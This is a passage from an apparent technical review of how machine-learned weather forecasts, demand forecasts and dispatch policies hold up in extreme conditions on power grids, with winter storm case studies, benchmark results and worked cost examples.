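A test that includes only actual records favours a model that predicts records too often, because it does not penalise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the cases in which a model had predicted a record, and HRES still performed better.

A later study co-written by Zhang, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on forecasts of 2022 weather made one to ten days ahead. HRES generally had the smallest errors when the test included only weather that actually broke records, but Aurora generally did best on a measure that also penalised false alarms.

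The study's error rates imply the following numbers for every 100 records that occurred.

| Type of record | HRES: missed | HRES: false alarms | Aurora: missed | Aurora: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47 | 99 | 73 | 11 |
| Cold | 49 | 43 | 65 | 10 |
| Wind | 62 | 62 | 90 | 6 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. From these figures, HRES is better for cold and wind records if a miss is more than about twice as harmful as a false alarm, and for heat records if it is more than about 3.3 times as harmful. A power shortage usually does far more harm than unnecessary preparation, so an operator who used both forecasts without adjusting them would probably prefer HRES. The measure that favoured Aurora can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, although the miss is more harmful in most grid decisions.

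These figures don't translate directly into power shortages, because a weather record at one grid point may not affect the power system. An operator can also correct for a known bias, for example by subtracting three degrees if a model is usually three degrees too mild in extreme cold.

Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had the least. They differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well the forecast values matched what happened. After *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's calibration, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. However, this method fits the correction to the test data, whereas an operator has to fit it to earlier weather, which may contain few comparable extremes.

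### Many forecasts instead of one

Learned models struggle with record-breaking weather partly because of how researchers train them. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C, its best forecast is 35 °C, even though that won't happen. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome, which may be the extreme one. Wessel and colleagues argue that this difference makes comparing the two unfair.

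An ensemble avoids the problem by producing dozens of forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw model output.

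| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected ECMWF | Raw ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over raw ECMWF, all temperatures | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Improvement over raw ECMWF, record heat | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The improvements are for forecasts three days ahead. The first row uses a score for the whole range of forecast temperatures, and the second uses one for the predicted probability of a record. The last row covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

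The learned ensembles kept their advantage in record heat, so they did not show the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 raw ECMWF forecasts made 12 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles had assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

The simple correction removed about as many complete misses as the learned models did, but it predicted too many records. For every 100 records that the corrected ensemble predicted three days ahead, 72 occurred, compared with 148 for the raw ensemble and about 97 for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities are therefore the most useful of the three for deciding how much reserve to hold.

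The size of the learned models' advantage depends on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. The results above use ECMWF's own estimate of conditions on a global grid. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles completely missed 50–52% of heat records, compared with 62–63% for the raw ECMWF ensemble. Against an older global dataset, the gap was much smaller, and the raw ECMWF ensemble did better on some night-time records.

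The study is strong evidence about heat, but it covers one year and doesn't test wind speed or cold records. In the comparison by Biegert and colleagues, Aurora's miss rate was highest for wind. Producing many forecasts may also help with wind, but a test on heat can't establish that, because temperature varies much more smoothly than wind across space and time.

### General models for energy data

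Another learned model can use the weather forecast to predict power output. Researchers have recently tried general time-series models for this. These are large networks, trained on data from many fields, that can forecast a new series without being trained on it.

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tested several time-series foundation models on wind, solar and demand data. Without further training, the models had normalised average errors ranging from 7.7% to more than 14%. Google's TimesFM generally did best, but even its errors were far too high for grid operations, according to the study. The wind and solar tests used individual sites, which are harder to predict than a whole region, where errors at different sites partly cancel out.

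The choice of inputs also matters more during storms. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes models that receive only past demand from those that also receive weather and calendar data. A model of the first kind has no information about a cold front arriving tomorrow. A model that receives the weather forecast can adjust its demand forecast before the front arrives, but any error in the weather forecast carries over. In unprecedented cold, it must also estimate how people will heat their homes at temperatures missing from its training data.

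These general models seem to have rarely been tested on storms, heatwaves or long calm spells. Their average errors are a poor guide to how they would perform in such weather, since PJM's ordinary demand forecasts were also very accurate on average just before they failed.

### Large misses in winter storms

Many US operators aim to keep demand forecast errors near or below 3%. PJM's forecast of the daily peak missed that target on only one day from 1 to 23 December 2022, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards. That day must have been 23 December, when the storm reached PJM.

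The table shows four large differences between forecast and actual demand in two winter storms. Some of the actual values are estimates.

| Grid and date | Forecast | Actual | Difference | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 December 2022 | 127,000 MW | 136,010 MW | 9,000 MW too low | 1 day |
| PJM, 24 December 2022, 08:00 | 119,745 MW | About 131,000 MW | About 11,000 MW too low | 26 hours |
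| PJM, 27 January 2026 | 147,347 MW | At most 140,049 MW | At least 7,300 MW too high | 5 days |
| ERCOT, 26 January 2026 | 84,500 MW | About 75,600 MW | About 8,900 MW too high | Before the storm |

#### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

The National Weather Service began warning of the cold on 14 December. On 22 December, PJM staff raised their forecast for the next day from 124,600 MW to 127,000 MW. Without that adjustment, the error would have been about 11,400 MW.

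Human judgement was less helpful the next day. When staff began preparing the forecast for 24 December, demand on the 23rd was still below the forecast. They concluded that the holiday was holding demand down and that the effect would last. Demand climbed to 136,010 MW that evening. Sotkiewicz shows that a forecast made at 05:45 on the 23rd for 08:00 on the 24th was 8.62% too low.

PJM doesn't say whether its models were neural networks or simpler statistical models, but they learned from past data. Three years of data would have reached back only to about December 2019, missing the February 2015 winter record that still stood when Winter Storm Elliott arrived. That omission may have contributed to the forecast error. However, the peak on 23 December wasn't among PJM's ten highest winter peaks, so the unusual part may have been the combination of a rapid freeze and a holiday weekend.

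PJM declared an emergency, cut exports and paid customers to use less power, but it avoided blackouts. Operators further south cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, though not all at once, and the Tennessee Valley Authority cut off customers for the first time in its history. FERC and NERC found that most of the operators at the centre of the storm had significantly underestimated peak demand. But power plant failures were the main cause of the blackouts, with unplanned outages peaking at 90,500 MW.

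#### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

Three years later, PJM overestimated demand instead. On 22 January it forecast 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th, but demand never rose above 140,049 MW during the storm. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error to milder temperatures than forecast and to closed schools and government offices. On the 27th, the wind-adjusted temperature was 6 °F higher than forecast. Schools often announce closures between 22:00 and 05:00, after PJM's 13:00 deadline for publishing the next day's demand forecast.

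Because of how the gas market works at weekends, PJM had to choose gas plants by 09:00 on 23 January for a period that ran until the 27th, before anyone could know the forecast was wrong. Gas prices at many trading points passed $100 per million British thermal units during the storm. PJM's slides include no estimate of what the unnecessary plants cost and no information on whether machine learning produced the weather or demand forecasts.

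The Texan figure probably wasn't a similar failure, because ERCOT had forecast demand on the assumption that no customers would cut their use. It later estimated that large customers, mostly oil and gas producers and cryptocurrency miners, had cut their use by about 9,000 MW. Adding those cuts back gives a peak of 84,558 MW, almost exactly the 84,500 MW forecast. The storm caused no general shortage, but a dispatcher who had relied on the forecast would have prepared for far more demand than the grid had to meet. ERCOT doesn't describe its forecasting method.

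The three cases therefore had different causes. A better weather model would probably have helped PJM in 2026, but it would have done little for ERCOT, where the uncertainty was about how customers would behave, and perhaps little for PJM in 2022.

#### Falling wind output

Wind can change supply just as quickly. During Elliott, wind farms on the Southwest Power Pool's grid in the central United States produced 17,900 MW when demand was high on 22 December, but 2,700 MW by 18:00 on 24 December. FERC and NERC describe the decline as gradual and don't compare it with a forecast, so these figures show how much output can fall in two days but don't measure forecast error.

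In a long dark, windless spell, an operator also needs to know when the wind will return. If it returns a day later than forecast, the operator may empty the batteries on the first evening and have nothing left for the second. In Texas during Fern, by contrast, strong wind on the evening of 25 January left more energy in the batteries for the following morning.

### Why the same error can cost $50,000 or $21 million

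An error in the demand forecast costs little if the operator has cheap plants ready to cover it. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW higher than forecast for one hour. The plant prices below are invented, but the cost of unserved energy, $35,685 per MWh, is Brattle's estimate for Texas.

| | 3,000 MW of spare capacity | 400 MW of spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Power from spare plants | 1,000 MW at $50 per MWh | 400 MW at $300 per MWh |
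| Unserved demand | 0 MW | 600 MW |
| Cost of the error | $50,000 | $21.5 million |

The forecast error is the same on both days, but it costs about 430 times as much on the second. An average error in megawatts would not reflect this difference.

Spare capacity also tends to be lowest when forecasts are worst. Severe cold raises demand, makes it less like the demand in the training data, and breaks power plants, all at once. It can also affect neighbouring grids at the same time, so an operator can't count on imports.

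On 23 December 2022, PJM expected to have about 158,000 MW of capacity. That would have left 22,000 MW to spare even at the actual peak, so the 9,000 MW forecast error alone was manageable. But plant outages rose by about 14,900 MW between 05:00 and 16:00, which reduced the margin to roughly 7,000 MW. PJM was also exporting about 6,000 MW at 16:00, and more plants were still failing. It declared the emergency at 17:30.

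A better forecast would have helped most if it had come early. By that evening, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants could no longer start in time, and PJM needed 72 hours' notice to recall another 1,692 MW from maintenance. An accurate forecast at noon on the 23rd would have come too late to use either, even though it would have reduced the day's average error.

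## Does the pattern hold on larger and more realistic systems?

Li and colleagues tested a learned policy on a single output with no power lines. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use more detailed systems, with up to 69 plants, and partly support the pattern. In three of them, researchers changed the conditions after training, and learned methods that had done well on familiar cases then cost more than a conservative method or produced schedules that no grid could carry out. In the fourth, policies trained by trial and error did worse than a simple rule even though conditions had not changed. None of the four studies gives the largest cost ratio on a single day, so we can't tell from them whether a ratio above 50 is unusual.

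### One cogeneration plant with noisy forecasts

Christianson and colleagues trained their network on 100 days of data and gave it forecasts for the next six 15-minute periods. To imitate distribution shift, they added normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ to these forecasts. They then compared the network's average cost with the tracking baseline's.

The network was cheaper than the baseline up to about σ = 30. Beyond that it was no longer cheaper, and its cost rose sharply as σ approached 100. The noise could not affect the baseline because it uses only current conditions, which stayed exact. The paper plots the network's costs without listing them. It reports a saving of 10–15% over the baseline with good forecasts, but this is for a version that can switch between the network and the baseline.

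The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from using a network. Model predictive control relies on the same forecasts and would also have acted on the errors, but Christianson and colleagues don't report its cost under noise. If it would have lost just as much, the problem is relying on bad forecasts rather than using a network.

Random noise is also only a stand-in for a changed season. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the average of six errors with a standard deviation of 30 has a standard deviation of only about 12. If an unfamiliar season makes every forecast 30 too low, the errors don't cancel. The Texas reserve study found lopsided errors of this kind. On the other hand, independent noise makes the forecast jump every 15 minutes, and the network may prepare for ramps that never come. A real change of season could therefore do either more damage than the noise or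 less.

It is also hard to say how large σ = 30 is, because the paper doesn't give the units and its formula adds noise of the same size to every forecast quantity, from temperature to steam demand.

In a second experiment, Christianson and colleagues added wind power to the system. The network's advantage over the baseline grew as wind rose to about 200 MW, probably because looking ahead helps more when the plant has to ramp more often. Near 400 MW the advantage shrank, though the network was still cheaper. They suggest that a short lookahead may not be enough to anticipate ramps on a system with this much wind. They don't say whether they retrained the network for each level of wind, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested distribution shift or just a harder problem.

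On average, the network did better than the method it was compared with when forecasts were good, and worse when they were very bad. The plots show only the average and one standard deviation on either side, which isn't enough to judge the network's worst days.

### A grid with 118 nodes

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest plant outputs that respect line and voltage limits. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 learned methods on the linear approximation of this problem that most US grids use, and 12 on the full equations. Its tests of changed conditions used a standard system with 118 nodes, 54 plants and 186 lines.

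Liu and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 cases, each a single snapshot of demand, so ramping plays no part. In the training data, demand at each node varied randomly around its usual level with a standard deviation of 12%. They then tested the methods in two new settings without retraining them. In one, they raised the standard deviation to 25% and kept the limits on plants and lines the same. In the other, the active-power-increase test, demand was much heavier, lines were congested, and the limits were different.

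The table shows results for a plain neural network on the linear version. The overload is the worst line's overload in each case, averaged over all cases.

| | Ordinary cases | Greater load variance | Active-power increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in plant outputs | 0.7% | 1.5% | 78.0% |
| Overload of the worst line | 0.9% | 2.5% | 146% |
| Cost relative to the optimum | 0.0% | −0.1% | −29.2% |

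With the full equations, the error in plant outputs rose from 0.3% to 1.5% and 87.1%.

Greater variance made the results moderately worse. Across all methods and measures, the typical error about tripled on the linear version and doubled with the full equations. Many of the new errors were still small because the original ones were small.

Nearly every method failed the active-power-increase test. The apparent 29% saving isn't real, because the schedules could not have been carried out. One plant, the slack generator, has to cover whatever power the others fail to supply, and this would have pushed it outside its limits by an average of about 1,800 MW, assuming the test system's usual scale of 100 MW per unit. For one method, a graph neural network, the software found no solution to the full equations in any of the cases.

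#### Why penalties in training didn't help

Five of the methods use physics-informed training, which penalises a model during training for breaking physical limits or optimality conditions. On the linear version, all five had worse (higher) combined violation scores than the plain network in the active-power-increase test, ranging from 28.5 to 34.8 compared with 27.6.

The penalties are based on the training system's limits and affect the networks' weights only during training. These networks receive only demand as an input, so they cannot respond when a line's limit changes. All five broke the new limit at the worst plant by almost exactly the same amount, about 206 MW, which suggests that their outputs were still within an old limit.

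Only two methods kept violations low, and both solve a new optimisation problem after the network has made its proposal:

- **Projection**, used on the linear version, finds the closest set of plant outputs that satisfies all the current limits. It had no violations, and its cost was 3.8% above the optimum.
- **Feasibility recovery**, used with the full equations, checks the network's proposal and solves the whole power-flow problem again if the proposal breaks a limit. It matched the optimum.

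The success of feasibility recovery is weak evidence for machine-learned dispatch. Even on ordinary cases, every proposal from the network failed the feasibility check, so a conventional solver had to run each time. In the active-power-increase test, the solver took about 45 times as long as the network. On a larger, 300-node system, the solver also failed in 10.8% of ordinary cases, which left the network's original proposal in place.

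Both methods had an advantage because they received the new limits. The test changed demand and limits together, so it doesn't measure how a network would perform under heavier demand alone. The test most closely resembles a grid that has gained both customers and new equipment since training.

#### Larger systems broke more limits

The plain network's combined violation score rose with system size, even without any change in conditions. On the linear version, the score was zero with 30 nodes, 0.03 with 118 and 0.99 with 300. It also rose with each increase in size under the full equations. Small test systems may therefore make learned dispatch look safer than it would be on a real grid.

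More training data didn't reliably reduce violations of plant limits. On the 118-node linear system, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 35,000 cases cut the neural network's output error from 1.79% to 0.32%, but its average violation rose from 0.1 MW to 1.3 MW. The cheapest dispatch often runs some plants exactly at their limits, so even a very accurate prediction can slightly violate them.

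Liu and colleagues compare every method with the optimum from a conventional solver and have no equivalent of the tracking baseline. A valid schedule from a learned method can therefore at best match the optimum. On ordinary cases, the networks' schedules came close to the optimal cost but still broke some limits.

### Choosing which of 51 plants to run

Pramita and O'Sullivan studied reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, using the cost of each decision as feedback. The policy chose which plants to run over 72 hours on the simplified Irish system. They trained the policy on 300 cases and tested it on 100 others.

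The extra costs below are relative to the optimum from a conventional solver. As before, the penalties price both unserved and surplus energy.

| Method | Average number of plants running | Extra fuel and start-up cost | Extra cost including penalties | Cases with less than 1 MWh unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 12.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Simple rule, 20% margin | 15.1 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 66% |
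| Reinforcement learning from scratch, best version | 27.6 | 43.5% | 48% | About 90% |
| Copy of optimal schedules | 12.9 | −0.9% | 253% | 0% |
| Copy with cautious further training | 14.8 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 71% |

The policies trained from scratch kept about twice as many plants running as the optimum, whichever algorithm, settings or version of the cost the researchers used. Their fuel and start-up costs were 39–64% above the optimum. The best version had fewer cases with a noticeable shortage than the simple rule, but it cost far more.

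#### Insurance against random decisions

Pramita and O'Sullivan trace much of this over-commitment to randomness in training. The program has to try different decisions to learn which are good, so it turns each plant on or off partly at random and independently of the other plants. As a result, it can switch off a plant that the grid needs by chance.

Each megawatt-hour of shortage costs $12,533, while a spare plant typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour to keep running. A spare plant therefore pays for itself if it prevents 0.08 to 0.24 MWh of shortage in that hour. During training, the policy learns to keep spare plants running as insurance, and it continues to do so after training ends and the random decisions stop.

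To test this explanation, the researchers took a policy that ran few spare plants and trained it further while randomly reversing some of its decisions. The average number of plants running rose from 15.0 to between 17.0 and 19.1, depending on the amount of randomness. When they also added comparable randomness to the simple rule, the policies trained from scratch cost 16–63% less than the rule.

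These policies were trained with random plant shutdowns and tested without them, which is also a difference between training and use, even though the weather had not changed. This difference is an incomplete explanation, however, because one version ended training with little randomness and still ran 26 or 27 plants, when the researchers' simulation predicted 18 or 19.

#### Copying the optimum

A policy can learn by copying optimal schedules instead of by trial and error. Policies trained by copying matched at least 98.9% of the decisions they were trained to copy. Even so, the one that copied the optimal schedules left an average of 2,453 MWh of demand unserved per case, because a few wrong decisions led to situations outside its training examples, where it made more mistakes.

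Further training in small steps largely fixed this. The resulting policy did cost less on average than the best simple rule once the comparison included shortages. But it still left a noticeable shortage in 29% of cases, which is too many for an operator to use it alone.

Pramita and O'Sullivan also used the policies to speed up the conventional solver. A policy identified the plants it rated least likely to be needed, and the solver kept those switched off and decided the rest. With the copied policy, the cost averaged 0.23% above that of the best known solution, but was 27.9% above it in the worst case. With the further-trained policy, the average was 0.10% and the worst case 1.1%. The copied policy's result is the closest match in these four studies to what Li and colleagues found, because the average barely indicates how bad the worst case is.

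The test cases were a random draw from the same benchmark, so they do not test the effect of changed weather. With real forecasts instead of perfect ones, some of the spare plants would have been useful as reserve, so over-commitment would probably look less wasteful.

### Three plants and a rise in demand

The clearest reversal comes from the smallest system, a grid with three nodes and three plants in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*. Two cheap plants can together supply 0.75 units of power. The third costs much more to run and is needed only when demand exceeds that.

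The researchers generated 30 days of training data, in which demand passed 0.75 only in a few peak hours. Each policy used a day-ahead demand forecast to decide which plants to run each hour. They trained three versions:

- The copying policy imitates the optimal decision for each training day.
- The cost-trained policy minimises operating cost while covering demand on every training day.
- The robust policy also has to allow for demand somewhat different from the training data.

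They tested all three on 30 new days like those in the training data and on 30 days with higher demand. Costs are totals for each set of 30 days, with unmet demand priced at $1,000 per unit for each hour.

| Policy | Cost, familiar demand | Unmet demand | Cost, higher demand | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | $5,093 | 0.28 | $11,023 | 4.85 |
| Cost-trained | $5,683 | 0.01 | $9,201 | 1.99 |
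| Robust | $6,709 | 0 | $8,726 | 0.59 |

When demand rose, the ranking of the policies by cost reversed completely. The copying policy, which was the cheapest on familiar days, became the most expensive. The third plant was nearly always off in its training examples, so the policy learned almost never to start that plant, whatever the forecast.

The copying policy's advantage on familiar days depends on a low price for shortages. The study's figures imply that the robust policy would have been cheaper on those days too if unmet demand had cost more than about $6,700 per unit-hour. The plants' running costs of $8 to $40 suggest that one unit is a megawatt. If so, Brattle's estimate of the cost of unmet demand in Texas is more than five times that threshold.

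The test shows how the failure happens but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. The researchers chose the higher demand so that its peaks would fall on both sides of the third plant's threshold, where this mistake matters most. All three policies were learned, so the study also doesn't compare them with an operator's ordinary rule.

For the three plants, the robust method saved 20.8% over the copying policy. The saving of up to 76.5% in the paper's abstract comes from a separate experiment on staff scheduling. In that experiment, the copying policy's cost under higher demand stayed at about $28,000 when its training set grew from 50 to 500 cases, all drawn from the original demand conditions.

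### Extra cost, broken limits and unserved demand

How a policy fails depends partly on the software around it. In the cogeneration study, the network's last layer forces the plant to meet demand within its capacity limits, so a bad decision can only raise the cost. Most methods in the power-flow benchmark have no such safeguard, and their bad decisions broke limits. In the two commitment studies, a separate program sets the output of the plants the policy has switched on. Switching on too many plants adds cost, while switching on too few leaves some demand unmet.

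Measuring only production cost would again have missed some of these failures. On the Irish system, the policy that copied the optimum had lower fuel and start-up costs than the optimum because it left demand unserved.

Operators also have different amounts of time to react to these failures. Software can check whether a proposed dispatch breaks any limits before anyone uses it. If too many plants are running, the operator can switch some off once they have run for their minimum time, and customers keep their power. A slow-starting plant that the policy left off is harder to replace, so over-commitment is usually the safer mistake, even when it costs far more on an ordinary day.

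### What is still missing?

Each study includes some features of a real grid and leaves out others.

| | Cogeneration | Power flow | Irish system | Three plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 1, with four turbines | 6, 54 or 69 | 51 | 3 |
| Decisions affect later periods | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on power lines | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plants switch on and off | No | No | Yes | Yes |
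| Forecast errors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deliberate change after training | Yes | Yes, with 54 plants | No | Yes |

The only study with all five features has three plants. Both studies with more than 50 plants leave out something that would make the problem much harder. The power-flow benchmark has no ramping or commitment, and the Irish system has no power lines or forecast errors. Large grids have thousands of nodes, and the results may not be the same at that size.

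The changes in conditions were also artificial: random noise, scaled-up demand or a different standard test case. No study trained a policy in one real season and tested it in another, or trained it on a real grid and tested it on the same grid after years of new solar and batteries.

Tests with real data can be very short. Ju and Crozier (2024), in *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, trained a reinforcement learning policy to operate a large battery beside a solar farm, using California electricity prices from 2023. They trained it on about 12 weeks of data and tested it on the following week, once in winter and once in summer.

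Ju and Crozier list profits for only one location. There, the policy earned more than both a simple buy-low, sell-high rule and model predictive control in four of six set-ups. The two exceptions were the set-ups without solar power. In the summer one, the policy lost $19,000 while model predictive control earned $30,000. The results are averages over ten training runs, which reduces the role of luck in training. But the six set-ups cover the same two test weeks with three sizes of solar farm, including none, so one price spike could have decided several results. Each test week also came directly after the training data, so the policy was never tested in a new season.

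A convincing test would cover several years on a model of a full-size grid, with real records of plant failures. Among the dispatch experiments, only the small ones by Li and colleagues trained a policy on one season's weather and tested it on others.

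## Does training for dispatch cost or for bad cases help?

Most forecasting models learn by minimising forecast error. Researchers have also trained models to lower the cost of the dispatch that follows from the forecast, or to perform well in conditions somewhat worse than those in the past data. Both approaches have lowered costs in simulations, usually by a few per cent. They also protect against some changes in conditions, but only the kinds that the researchers planned for.

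### Why a more accurate forecast can cost more

Suppose net demand in a given hour is 400 MW on four days out of five and 600 MW on the fifth. The dispatcher must set the plant's output in advance. Each surplus megawatt costs $20, and each missing megawatt costs $200 because the operator has to buy power at short notice.

| Forecast, used as the schedule | Average error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
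| 400 MW | 40 MW | $8,000 |
| 440 MW, the expected value | 64 MW | $7,040 |
| 600 MW | 160 MW | $3,200 |

The forecast with the smallest average error leads to the highest dispatch cost. The 600 MW forecast has four times the error but leads to less than half the cost, because it is never too low.

An extra megawatt saves $200 on days with a shortage and costs $20 on other days, so it is worth scheduling if the chance of a shortage exceeds 20/220, or about 9%. If net demand could take many values, the best schedule would be roughly its 91st percentile. In the simplified problem, surplus and shortage cost the same, so this reason to schedule above the middle of the range no longer applies.

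Accuracy still matters in this example, because an optimiser given the correct probabilities, 80% and 20%, would choose 600 MW. Problems arise when the forecast is a single number, or when an imperfect model reduces low-cost errors but increases high-cost ones.

### Training on the cost of the dispatch

Decision-focused training puts the optimiser inside the training loop:

1. The model forecasts demand, wind or solar output.
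2. An optimiser uses the forecast to choose a dispatch.
3. The program calculates what that dispatch would have cost, given what actually happened.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to lower that cost, whatever this does to the forecast error.

The model still produces a forecast, so it isn't a learned policy.

In step 4, the program must calculate how a small change in the forecast affects the cost. Most optimisers provide part of this as a shadow price, the amount by which total cost would rise if an area needed one more megawatt. This approach works poorly for unit commitment, because a slightly higher demand forecast usually leaves every plant's on/off status unchanged but occasionally switches one on.

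Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, tested decision-focused training on public data from European grids. The model predicted wind and solar output in each zone, with a standard deviation for its uncertainty. The schedule used the predicted output minus one standard deviation. Each unit of shortfall cost 80 and each unit of surplus cost 5, on top of the cost of running the other plants.

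On a four-zone German grid, training on cost instead of accuracy lowered the average cost by 2.82% but made the forecasts 18.5% worse on the energy score, which measures how well a range of predicted outcomes matches the actual one. On a nine-zone grid covering Germany and its neighbours, the saving was 3.31%, and it rose to 5.19% with twice as much wind and solar power. Doubling the price of a shortage reduced the 3.31% saving to 2.76%.

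Manoharan also gradually increased the weight on accuracy in the cost-trained model's objective. The energy score improved by 12%, from 4.41 to 3.87, while the average cost changed by less than 0.1% and in no consistent direction. This was a single training run, so it is weak evidence about small differences, but it suggests that an operator may not have to give up much accuracy. If the 18.5% gap also held in this run, the accuracy-trained model scored about 3.72, and the model trained on both was only 4% less accurate while keeping the whole cost saving.

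Some of that saving may come from correcting for a poorly sized safety margin. Both models had to use a margin of one standard deviation, which may be too wide or too narrow for these prices. Only a model trained on cost can compensate by shifting its forecast. An operator might get part of the benefit more simply by keeping the model trained on accuracy and choosing the margin that would have cost least in the past.

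The test also treated every hour separately, without ramp limits, reserves or unit commitment. Manoharan compares the results with a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, who let the operator buy reserve a day ahead and adjust the dispatch in real time. Their saving was 0.80–2.02%, even though their method also modelled how forecast errors at different places are correlated. One likely reason for the small saving is that real-time adjustment had already removed part of the cost of a bad forecast.

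### A perfect solar forecast with uncertain demand

Xu and colleagues found a larger gap between accuracy and cost on a 14-node test system with four solar plants. Each dispatch had two stages, a schedule based on the forecast and a correction once the actual solar output was known.

| Solar forecast | Average percentage error | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | £456.36 |
| Trained on accuracy | 6.89% | £491.52 |
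| Trained on cost | 22.68% | £474.21 |

The cost-trained model had more than three times the error of the accurate forecast, but its dispatch cost was 3.5% lower. This closed about half of the cost gap between the accurate forecast and a perfect one, mostly because the model predicted too little solar power, so the operator rarely had to buy expensive corrections. However, Xu and colleagues first trained the forecaster on all 8,760 hours of one year and then reported costs for those same hours, so the result is poor evidence of what would happen in a new year.

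They then let demand differ from its forecast at the correction stage and searched a fixed range for the demand that would cost the most to meet. In this test, the worst-case cost could be higher with a perfect solar forecast than with the cost-trained forecast.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Demand is expected to be 1,000 MW, and solar output will be exactly 300 MW. A perfect solar forecast leads to a schedule of 700 MW from other sources, while a forecast of 270 MW leads to a schedule of 730 MW. If demand turns out to be 1,050 MW, the first schedule is 50 MW short and the second is 20 MW short. At the earlier prices, these shortfalls cost $10,000 and $4,000. If demand is exactly 1,000 MW, the first schedule adds no cost and the second wastes $600.

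The low solar forecast helps here because it happens to leave spare capacity that can cover demand errors. An operator with a perfect solar forecast would do better to use that forecast unchanged and hold separate reserve for demand errors, since the amount of reserve could then depend on how uncertain demand is.

Xu and colleagues also trained a forecaster specifically for this situation. Their program finds the most expensive demand for each training hour, adds it to the training problem, retrains the forecaster, and repeats until the worst case stops getting worse. This lowered the worst-case cost further and raised the ordinary cost only slightly. The accuracy-trained forecaster did worst under uncertain demand. But training is slow, and even the basic cost-based version did not finish within an hour on a 118-node system.

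### What a cost-trained forecast loses

A forecast trained to minimize cost depends on the prices used in training. In the example with 400 MW and 600 MW days, suppose the cost of a surplus rises from $20 to $60 per megawatt. The 600 MW schedule, which was the cheapest, is now the most expensive, at $9,600 on average. The 400 MW schedule still costs $8,000. An operator with an accurate probability forecast could solve the problem again with the new price, but a model trained to output 600 MW would have to be retrained.

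Xu and colleagues propose a check for such cases. It calculates how training would adjust the forecaster under the old dispatch problem and under the new one. If the adjustments mostly agree, the old forecaster will probably still be useful. If they often conflict, the operator should retrain it. The check needs examples of the new problem, so it works only after someone has noticed the change.

Unintended errors also become harder to spot. If a model's forecasts are off by 22.68% by design, comparing them with what happened is much less informative. The operator would also have to monitor costs, which vary for many other reasons.

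Training on cost doesn't prevent failures on rare days either. Li and colleagues trained their network on dispatch cost throughout, and it still failed badly in autumn.

### Preparing for a worse distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation makes the training conditions harder. It assumes that future data may follow a somewhat different distribution from past data and chooses the decision with the lowest average cost under the worst such distribution. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, write the problem in essentially this form:

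min_w max_P E_P[f(w, x)], over all distributions P with D(P, P_0) ≤ ε

Here w is the decision, or the weights of the model that makes it, and x is the uncertain quantity, such as net demand. The cost is f(w, x), and E_P is its average under P. P_0 is the distribution of the past data, D measures how far P is from P_0, and the radius ε is the largest value of D allowed.

Suppose again that net demand can only be 400 MW or 600 MW, but that it was 600 MW on just 5% of past days. That is below the 9% threshold, so the cheapest schedule for the past data is 400 MW. Let D be the Wasserstein distance in the earlier cost bound, which here is the change in net demand averaged over all days. A radius of 10 MW means that D can be at most 10 MW. Turning a 400 MW day into a 600 MW day adds 200 MW, so this radius allows the change on another 5% of days, raising the share of 600 MW days to 10%.

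The best schedule is now 582 MW. At that level, a 400 MW day and a 600 MW day cost the same, so changing how often each occurs can't raise the average cost.

| Futures allowed for | Best schedule | Average cost if 5% of days need 600 MW | Average cost if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data only | 400 MW | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Up to 10% of days at 600 MW | 582 MW | $3,636 | $3,636 |
| Any mixture of days from 400 to 800 MW | 764 MW | $7,073 | $6,473 |

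A radius below about 8 MW would change nothing, because the share of 600 MW days would stay under 9%. In the last row, the dispatcher is too cautious, preparing for 800 MW days that never come and paying more than three times the minimum cost if the future resembles the past. Even if 600 MW days become four times as common, this schedule costs far more than the moderate one.

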